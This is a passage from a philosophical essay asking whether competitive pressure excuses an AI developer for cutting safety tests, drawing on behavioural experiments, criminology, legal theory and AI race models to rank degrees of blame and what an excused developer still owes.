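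Bennett and colleagues did not measure what garage owners considered acceptable, so their study can't show whether norms restrained anyone. The comparison with A is also imperfect, because drivers wanted the garage to cheat, while few of A's customers wanted an unsafe model. A's customers wanted a new model soon, and some might have left if they had known which tests were missing.

Competition may also lead carmakers to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating. The researchers compared cars' actual emissions with the strength of competition, measured partly by how many similar models a buyer could choose.

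### When someone else would do it anyway

The replacement argument fails for A's accident because B's model would not have injured the same people. But managers may still be more willing to do wrong if they believe refusing would change nothing.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports an experiment with 252 people, mostly students, in Bonn. Each person could take €10 and have a healthy mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money.

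The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and all eight of a group's mice died if even one member took the money. Of these participants, 58.6% took it, and every group lost all its mice. If everyone who would have taken the money alone would also have taken it in a group, being in a group changed the decision of about 23% of those who would otherwise have refused (12.6 ÷ 54).

People were much more likely to take the money if they thought refusing would not save the mice. Yet Falk and colleagues estimated that about 14% would refuse whatever they expected the others to do. People in groups also chose more selfishly in a second experiment, where the choice was between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. When people decided in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that someone before them had taken it. These experiments measured what people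 expected others to do, not what they thought others would approve of.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, compared three markets in which five buyers and five sellers traded with one another. Every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In the first market, each person could make only one trade, so anyone who refused reduced the total. In the second, each could make up to three. In the third, any trader could take over all the trades that others refused.

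In the last market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that brought only a tiny profit, compared with 16% where each person could trade once and 32% where each could trade three times. In the least profitable trades, the buyer and seller had only €0.20 to share. Ziegler and colleagues formed some groups entirely of people with moderate concern for the charity, and those groups traded just as much, so the result was not caused by a few unusually selfish people.

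Social norms did not prevent it either. Participants thought trading was about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but they were far less likely to refrain from trading when someone else could take their place.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a series of experiments on the same excuse. Their results were consistent with a clear social norm limiting its effect. In a 2017 version of the paper, they reported more definitely that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to act selfishly where there was no norm.

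These findings are hard to reconcile fully. Perhaps people follow a norm when they face a single temptation but abandon it in a busy market where they repeatedly see others trade. Repetition can matter. In a 2013 experiment, 45.9% of people deciding alone agreed to have a mouse killed for €10, compared with 75.9% of people in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the difference, then ran further versions showing that it came from deciding repeatedly, not from trading. But Ziegler and colleagues gave people deciding alone as many rounds as the traders, so repetition can't explain their result.

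Excuses may also change norms. Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, describes an experiment, run with Alexander Danzer, on 2,414 German adults. Participants chose between a cheaper product with higher carbon emissions, such as a flight, and a more expensive one with lower emissions, such as a train journey. Some first read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might.

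People who read this excuse chose the cheaper, more polluting products more often than people who read nothing. They also thought such choices were more common and more socially acceptable. But the excuse did not affect choices significantly more than a plain statement that other people could buy the products too. The information about other buyers may therefore explain most of the excuse's effect on choices.

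Participants overestimated how many others would choose the polluting product by 11 to 23 percentage points on average. A's managers could make a similar mistake about their rivals. But telling participants the true figures in a later round did not change their choices, so better information about B might not be enough to make A wait.

### Evidence about AI developers

In a 2026 working paper, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built a mathematical model of companies racing to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. They assume that companies see enormous value in being first, that unsafe AI might cause a catastrophe, and that a company can't spend the same resources on both speed and safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes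 the paper.

In the model, each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more companies enter. AI arrives sooner, and the chance of catastrophe rises. Companies may keep racing when they expect the whole race to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose A has a one-in-five chance of winning if it joins the race, and winning is worth 100 to it. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for A, and its probability is 10% if A stays out and 11% if A joins. A's expected loss is then 100 if it stays out (0.10 × 1,000) and 90 if it joins (0.11 × 1,000, minus an expected prize of 0.20 × 100). A does better by joining, though it would prefer that nobody raced.

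But this calculation leaves out the losses to everyone else. If a thousand other people would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, A's decision to join raises their expected losses by 10 each, or 10,000 in total, and improves A's position by only 10. So the model can explain why a company joins a race, but it doesn't show that joining is permissible.

The model also gives A's plea only limited support. In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. However, Anthropic assumed in arguing for its February 2026 policy that less careful developers would carry on. How rivals respond in practice may depend on whether they believe the commitment, and a company that has already dropped one promise may find it harder to convince them.

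The findings on policy are also mixed. Limiting access to computing power does not always make the race safer. When only a few companies compete, giving them more resources can let them spend more on safety. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could also encourage private companies to be more careful.

A model of this kind shows what follows from its assumptions. It can't show how many weeks of testing a real company cuts when a rival is about to release a system. It also can't show whether managers could have resisted the pressure, because companies in such models choose whatever benefits them most.

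Measuring that would require records like those from New York, showing how long many AI releases were tested and how close the nearest rival was each time. There seems to be no such data for AI developers. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the tests, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess some recent models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Shorter tests may be less thorough, or they may do the same work faster.

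The pledges to pause that several developers have weakened can't fill this gap. Announced delays, such as Anthropic's six-week one, can't either, because they don't show what companies do when they announce nothing.

### How offenders use the plea

In 1957 the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that most young offenders accept ordinary moral rules but set them aside using what the pair called techniques of neutralization. Offenders might deny that they were responsible, deny that they did any harm, or claim that the victim deserved it. They might also attack their critics or appeal to loyalty to their friends. Sykes and Matza thought that people often use these techniques before they offend, and that this makes the offence easier to commit.

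A's managers could deny responsibility by saying "Our rival forced our hand," attack their critics by saying "Our critics ignore everyone else," and appeal to loyalty by saying "We had to protect our staff."

The criminologist Michael Benson interviewed 30 people convicted of white-collar crimes for a study published in 1985. Those who had broken antitrust law tended to present their conduct as a normal part of their business. Interviews after a conviction can't show whether people thought this way before the crime or only afterward. Holzmann's experiment is better evidence on timing because participants read the excuse before they chose.

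Some offenders reject the excuse that someone else would have done the same. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses before it collapsed in 2001, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Falk and colleagues quote the remark from a book of interviews with corporate offenders.

This research gives us reason to be suspicious of A's plea, but it doesn't show that the plea is false. People who were really under pressure would say much the same as people who were not, so A's accounts and its records from the time are better evidence than the wording of its excuse.

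### How many people would have given way

The more people resist a pressure, the less it excuses those who give in. Suppose that 95 out of 100 conscientious managers in D's position would have skipped the tests. We could then infer little from D's decision to skip them about whether its managers cared less about strangers than most people do. We could infer a great deal if 95 out of 100 would have waited.

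The effect of pressure is how many more people do wrong under it than without it. In the mouse experiment, 58.6% of people in groups took the money, compared with 46.0% of people who decided alone, a difference of 12.6 percentage points. Similarly, if half of all developers would cut their tests just to save money, even without competitors, competition can't explain why that half cut them.

Even very common wrongdoing may have little excuse. The 83% who tried to make barely profitable trades at UNICEF's expense would have lost only a few cents by refusing, which was not too much to ask. Being in the majority didn't make their trades right either. When Ziegler and colleagues asked 1,022 participants about taking €1 instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF, 841 called it socially inappropriate. To be excused by what other companies did, A's managers would have to show that those companies gave way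 to avoid a serious loss, and that they faced the same kind of loss.

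## How pressure can reduce blame while the standard stays put

If A's managers can show that they faced a serious loss and that most conscientious managers would have done the same, they may deserve less blame for cutting the tests. But if other developers see A forgiven, they may start to treat two weeks of testing as acceptable. Anyone who thinks pressure can reduce A's blame while the standard stays at eight weeks has to explain how to prevent that.

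### Rules for the public and rules for judges

*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) starts from Jeremy Bentham's observation that a ban on stealing and an instruction to judges to punish thieves are two different laws, because they concern different acts by different people. Dan-Cohen calls rules that guide the public "conduct rules" and rules that guide officials "decision rules". A judge who sentences a thief follows a decision rule, which may be more lenient than the conduct rule the public hears.

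Dan-Cohen imagines a society in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms. He uses it to settle a dispute about duress between Stephen, who wanted the law to stay firm when people are tempted to break it, and those who thought it unfair to demand more of defendants than judges could manage themselves. Both sides get what they want, because the public hears only that robbery is a crime, while the judges hear that they should not punish someone who robbed under duress.

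For AI developers, the conduct rule would be to test for eight weeks. Under the decision rule, anyone responding to a developer that fell short would consider the pressure it was under. We can consistently tell A that it owed eight weeks and that it deserves less blame than a company under no pressure.

### When companies expect forgiveness

Real developers can know both rules. Dan-Cohen accepts that outside the soundproof rooms, a lenient decision rule may have side effects on conduct, because people who know about it may take the prohibition less seriously. He notes that even in the imaginary society, people might guess the rules officials follow from the pattern of their decisions.

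Frontier developers would quickly guess that a regulator was being lenient, since they employ lawyers to study what regulators do. If a regulator went easy on A and two other companies because their rivals were about to release, B's lawyers would expect the same treatment. In practice, the rule would become eight weeks unless a rival is about to release. Leniency would also weaken the rule when developers are most tempted to break it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

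One response is to keep the leniency obscure. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges might declare that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then acquit ignorant defendants on the technical ground that the offence requires knowledge of the law. Ordinary readers would understand the declaration, but few would follow the technicality. Dan-Cohen thinks the law sometimes works in roughly this way, but does not endorse the practice. The approach would fail in the AI industry, because developers' lawyers would understand the technicality and the people injured might not.

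Other replies don't require secrecy. A regulator could judge each case on its facts, so that B could infer little from leniency towards A unless B was in the same position. This makes forgiveness harder to predict, but only up to a point, because a fair regulator has to treat similar companies alike and publish its reasons. After a few decisions, a careful reader could forecast the next one.

The regulator could also refuse to promise leniency in advance. Dan-Cohen points out that nobody is likely to complain about being punished less than they expected, so officials can announce a strict rule and apply it mercifully without cheating anyone. But if they show mercy every time, companies will stop believing the announcement. The regulator could reduce this problem by following Gardner's view that people lose an excuse if they let the prospect of it guide their decision. An internal message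 saying "the regulator will understand" would then count against A.

Another safeguard is to make the excuse harder to claim. Silver and Garofalo put the burden of proof on the company, which must show that it really faced the disadvantage it claims. A regulator could require A to hand over its accounts, test records and the messages its managers sent while deciding. A company that only wanted to sell sooner would hesitate to produce those messages. The difficulty should come from disclosure, not legal fees, which would deter D, the small developer three months from closure, more than they would deter A.

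Full compensation is the most useful of these safeguards because it limits what a company can gain from leniency. If A must pay for all the harm it does, however sympathetic its story, it still has a financial reason to test. That reason is weaker if investigators might never trace the harm to A, or if the damage could exceed everything A owns. Insurance could help with the second problem. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers form an insurance company owned by its policyholders. They could use it to police one another and set minimum standards. Each member would have a reason to object if another skipped its tests, because they would all share the cost of any resulting harm.

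Payment alone isn't enough, though. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Dan-Cohen discusses, pointed out that a fine differs from a tax because a fine responds to a breach of duty. A company that budgets for compensation and keeps skipping tests is treating the payment as a tax, so some blame has to remain to show that the company has breached its duty to strangers.

These safeguards reduce the side effects of leniency without abolishing them, which gives regulators another reason to be stricter than moral critics.

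### What raises or lowers the blame

Sliwa (2020), in *Excuse without Exculpation*, argues that excuses come in different strengths, whereas many philosophers treat an excuse as something a person either has or lacks. If you miss a friend's birthday party, a debilitating migraine is a better excuse than a slight headache. Sliwa thinks we can often say who is more to blame without being able to say by how much. We can find out by comparing two cases of the same wrong that differ in one fact and asking whether that fact changes our judgement.

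*Difficulty & quality of will* (Hartford 2022) argues that difficulty reduces blame only as far as it makes us less sure that the person cared too little. Someone who misses a friend's piano recital because of a snowstorm may still care about the friend. Someone who stays home on a mild evening because they find supporting friends tedious may also find it hard to go, but that difficulty comes from not caring enough. Similarly, A's managers can't use the pain of waiting as an excuse if it came from hating to see B win.

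Six facts are especially relevant to A:

| Fact | Less blame | More blame |
|---|---|---|
| What A stood to lose | The company itself | One bad quarter |
| The harm it risked | Minor, and to people who accepted the risk | Grave, and to strangers |
| Alternatives | It tried the safer options first | It went straight to cutting tests |
| Candour | It said which tests were missing | It let people think it had finished |
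| Its part in the pressure | It kept money in reserve for delays | It spent the reserve on growth |
| Common rules | It pressed for a rule binding everyone | It opposed one |

Candour matters for a different reason from the rest. Announcing the missing tests doesn't relieve the pressure on A, but it lets hospitals and other cautious customers wait. Hiding the omission is also a separate wrong from cutting the tests. Sliwa gives the example of a man who makes a remark in a foreign language that is both racist and sexist. He may have an excuse for the sexism, which he didn't notice, but none for the racism, which was obvious even to him. A might likewise have some excuse for cutting the tests but none for saying it had completed them.

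Customers who would leave if they learned that a model is poorly tested are the people who most need to know. This weakens any claim by A that competition forced it to lie too, to keep those customers.

### Four versions of Developer A

Four hypothetical versions of A each cut their tests from eight weeks to two, and each one's model injures a dozen strangers, none fatally. The skipped tests would probably have found the fault. None of the four can show that its early release made the public safer, so all four did wrong.

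Cornered A would have closed within two months if it had waited. It had kept enough money for a delay, but an investor broke a promise. It asked other investors for time, tried and failed to arrange a limited release, and told customers which tests were missing. It had also campaigned for a testing rule that would bind every developer. Cornered A deserves the least blame of the four, but it still deserves some, because its managers knew they were putting strangers at risk to save a business.

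Hasty A is the same as Cornered A except that its managers never looked for an alternative. Even if no alternative would have worked, and looking would have made no difference to the people who were hurt, Hasty A is still more to blame than Cornered A. Its managers didn't know that no alternative would work, and people who cared enough about the danger would have checked.

Comfortable A also never looked for an alternative, and it would have survived the delay with one poor year. Its managers are much more to blame than managers who feared closure, because they exposed strangers to injury for money the company could do without. Fear of closure might have led even managers who cared a good deal about the public to do the same.

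Concealing A is like Comfortable A, except that it told its customers it had run all eight weeks of tests. It is the most to blame because it took the risk and also took away other people's chance to avoid it.

The companies, from least to most blameworthy, are Cornered A, Hasty A, Comfortable A and Concealing A. Each is worse than the one before it in one respect and better in none, so the order holds however much weight we give to each fact. But reasonable people could disagree about whether a company near closure that lied about its tests is more to blame than a comfortable one that told the truth. A points system would produce an answer, but that answer would depend on how many points someone had chosen to assign to a lie.

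Prior fault could also change the order. If Cornered A had run short of money because it gambled its reserve on growth, it might be more to blame than Hasty A.

### When strangers' lives are at risk

Some critics would reject this ranking and say that pressure should never reduce blame when a company has put strangers' lives at risk. Hartford's examples support their view. During a school shooting in Florida, a police officer waited outside instead of confronting the gunman. The captain of the *Costa Concordia* escaped in a lifeboat while many people were still on board his sinking ship. Many people condemned both men even though their lives were in danger.

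Hartford explains such reactions by what people owe in a particular role or relationship. In the film *Force Majeure*, a father runs from an avalanche and leaves his wife and children behind. He showed too little concern for his family, whereas a waiter who ran would not have. A's managers run a company that makes dangerous models, so protecting the public from those models is part of their job. If fear of death does little to excuse the captain, fear of losing customers should do even less to excuse them.

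This argument is strong when the danger is grave and the managers know it. Even Cornered A could claim almost no mitigation for skipping tests of whether its model could help with biological weapons, and a regulator could reasonably refuse to reduce the penalty at all, because the side effects of leniency would be too dangerous.

But this objection goes too far as a rule for every case. Almost any widely used product puts some lives at slight risk, so critics would need to say how much risk rules out leniency. They would also have to blame Cornered A and Concealing A equally once the risk reached that level. Even in the captain's case, leaving a sinking ship out of boredom would be worse than leaving in terror.

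### When almost nobody meets the standard

The opposite objection is that a standard nearly every developer fails to meet is the wrong standard. It seems better to ask for something achievable than to demand eight weeks and then forgive everyone. Rosen's point that people can be decent without being perfectly committed to morality somewhat supports this, since a rule that only the perfectly committed could follow would be of little practical help to the rest of us.

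But Rosen's point concerns what a failure shows about a person, and a person may escape blame and still have done wrong. On Gardner's account, doing as well as most people is not enough even for an excuse. So the number of companies that fail does not settle whether the failure is justified or excused. It is more useful to ask why they fail.

If no developer could manage eight weeks of tests even when all its rivals ran them too, the standard is too demanding and should change. The same is true if the necessary methods do not exist, as Anthropic argued about the highest level of security. But if every developer could manage eight weeks as long as the others also waited, the tests are feasible and the industry lacks a common rule. Cutting the standard to two weeks would then leave the models as dangerous as before and remove a reason to seek that rule.

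Four weeks of testing might also find every fault that eight weeks does. If so, A should publish the evidence and propose four weeks for everyone. It should do this before a rival's launch gives it a reason to want shorter testing.

### What an excused developer still owes

Sliwa says that a wrong leaves a "normative footprint" of new duties and permissions. The wrongdoer may have to acknowledge the wrong, listen to complaints, explain, apologise and make amends. The victim may be entitled to feel angry, and other people to withdraw their trust. An excuse makes the footprint smaller. Someone who breaks a promise to bake a cake because a toddler fell ill may owe a sincere apology, but not a pan of brownies to make up for it.

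Cornered A can still owe its victims as much compensation as Concealing A does, even if an excuse shrinks what a wrongdoer owes in other ways. Brownies are an extra gesture, whereas a medical bill is a loss that somebody has to bear. Suppose one of the injured people has $40,000 in medical bills and lost wages. If A paid only half because B had put it under pressure, that person would have to cover $20,000 because of a problem between A and B.

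Tort law works similarly. In *Inexcusable Wrongs*, Goldberg (2015) observes that it accepts few excuses, although criminal law and everyday morality accept many. He attributes this to its purpose, which is to let victims hold wrongdoers answerable to them. Harvard Law School's *Goldberg marks his appointment as Eli Goldston Professor of Law* quotes him as saying that even "a pretty good explanation for why we did wrong" does not relieve us of responsibility. Cornered A and Concealing A would therefore both owe the $40,000. Concealing A might also face a heavier penalty, owe a more public apology and wait longer to regain its customers' trust.

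A has to acknowledge that two weeks was too short. Saying that "competition forced us to make difficult choices" would not be enough, because A would not be admitting any wrong. A may still mention B. Sliwa sees nothing odd in offering an excuse while asking for forgiveness, as people do when they apologise for snapping at someone and explain that they have been anxious.

A should also publish which tests it skipped and what the fault was, so that users can protect themselves and other developers can look for the same fault.

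A should start returning to the standard at once. Its model is still in use and nobody has run the other six weeks of tests, so A should run them now and withdraw the model if they reveal a serious danger. Once the pressure eases, perhaps because B announces a delay or A finds new funding, A's next model should get the full eight weeks. If A still tests for only two weeks after that, people will reasonably doubt that pressure was ever the reason.

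Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the values and character that the company wants its models to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It said that competition, limited time and resources, and immature science shaped its own efforts in this non-ideal environment, but that it still took full responsibility for its actions.

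A company that wants to honestly cite pressure as an excuse needs both parts of that statement. But the same passage describes Anthropic's strategy as a bet that taking part in AI development is better than abstaining, which is a justification rather than an excuse. It also doesn't identify any specific safety measure that fell short. If one of its models injured someone, Anthropic would still have to tell that person what the company had done wrong.

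### Who may condemn A

A could admit all this and still ask what right its critics have to condemn it. Philosophers call that right the standing to blame. Silver and Garofalo suggest that the public may lack this standing. Their suggestion combines two complaints about the critics, that they would have done the same and that they helped create the situation.

G. A. Cohen called the first reply "Look who's talking" and the second "You're involved in it yourself" (quoted in Todd 2019, *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*). A could give the first reply to B, which also tests for two weeks, and the second to an investor who had demanded the early release. In Cohen's example, a Nazi officer can't condemn a subordinate for obeying orders the officer gave, but the rest of us can. So even if A has a good reply to one critic, others can still criticize it.

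Todd argues that involvement removes standing only when it shows that the critic isn't committed to the values behind the criticism. If that is right, Silver and Garofalo's suggestion is too broad. Someone who enjoys cheap AI products but supports compulsory testing may criticise A. A legislator who voted against compulsory testing to get new models sooner has much weaker standing to denounce A for rushing. The two rivals have strong standing because they still test for eight weeks in the same market. *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* notes that philosophers have not agreed on the conditions for standing, but any plausible list seems unlikely to disqualify a whole population at once.

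A government that encouraged the race may still have the authority to punish A for running in it, even if it has lost the standing to blame A. Lacey and Pickard (2020), in *Why Standing to Blame May be Lost but Authority to Hold Accountable*, illustrate this distinction with a family example. Parents leave their son in charge of his younger sister, with instructions to send her to her room if she misbehaves. He provokes her until she starts throwing things. He is in no position to lecture her about her character, but he may still send her to her room. If he let her wreck the house because he had lost his standing to blame her, he would be at fault both for provoking her and for failing to do what his parents asked.

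Lacey and Pickard conclude that criminal law exists mainly to regulate harmful conduct, and that officials may do this even when they share responsibility for the conduct. A regulator could therefore order A to withdraw its model and finish the tests, even if the same government had spent years urging developers to move faster. But the regulator should perhaps not accuse A of greed. Lacey and Pickard add that severe injustice can call a state's authority into question, but they have in mind offenders who grew up in poverty or under oppression, which does not describe a frontier developer.

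The injured people usually have the best standing to blame A. They did not cut tests or press A to cut them, and A can hardly tell them that its release is none of their business. If one of them were a manager at B who had also cut tests, A could answer his criticism by pointing to his own conduct, but it would still have to pay his medical bills.
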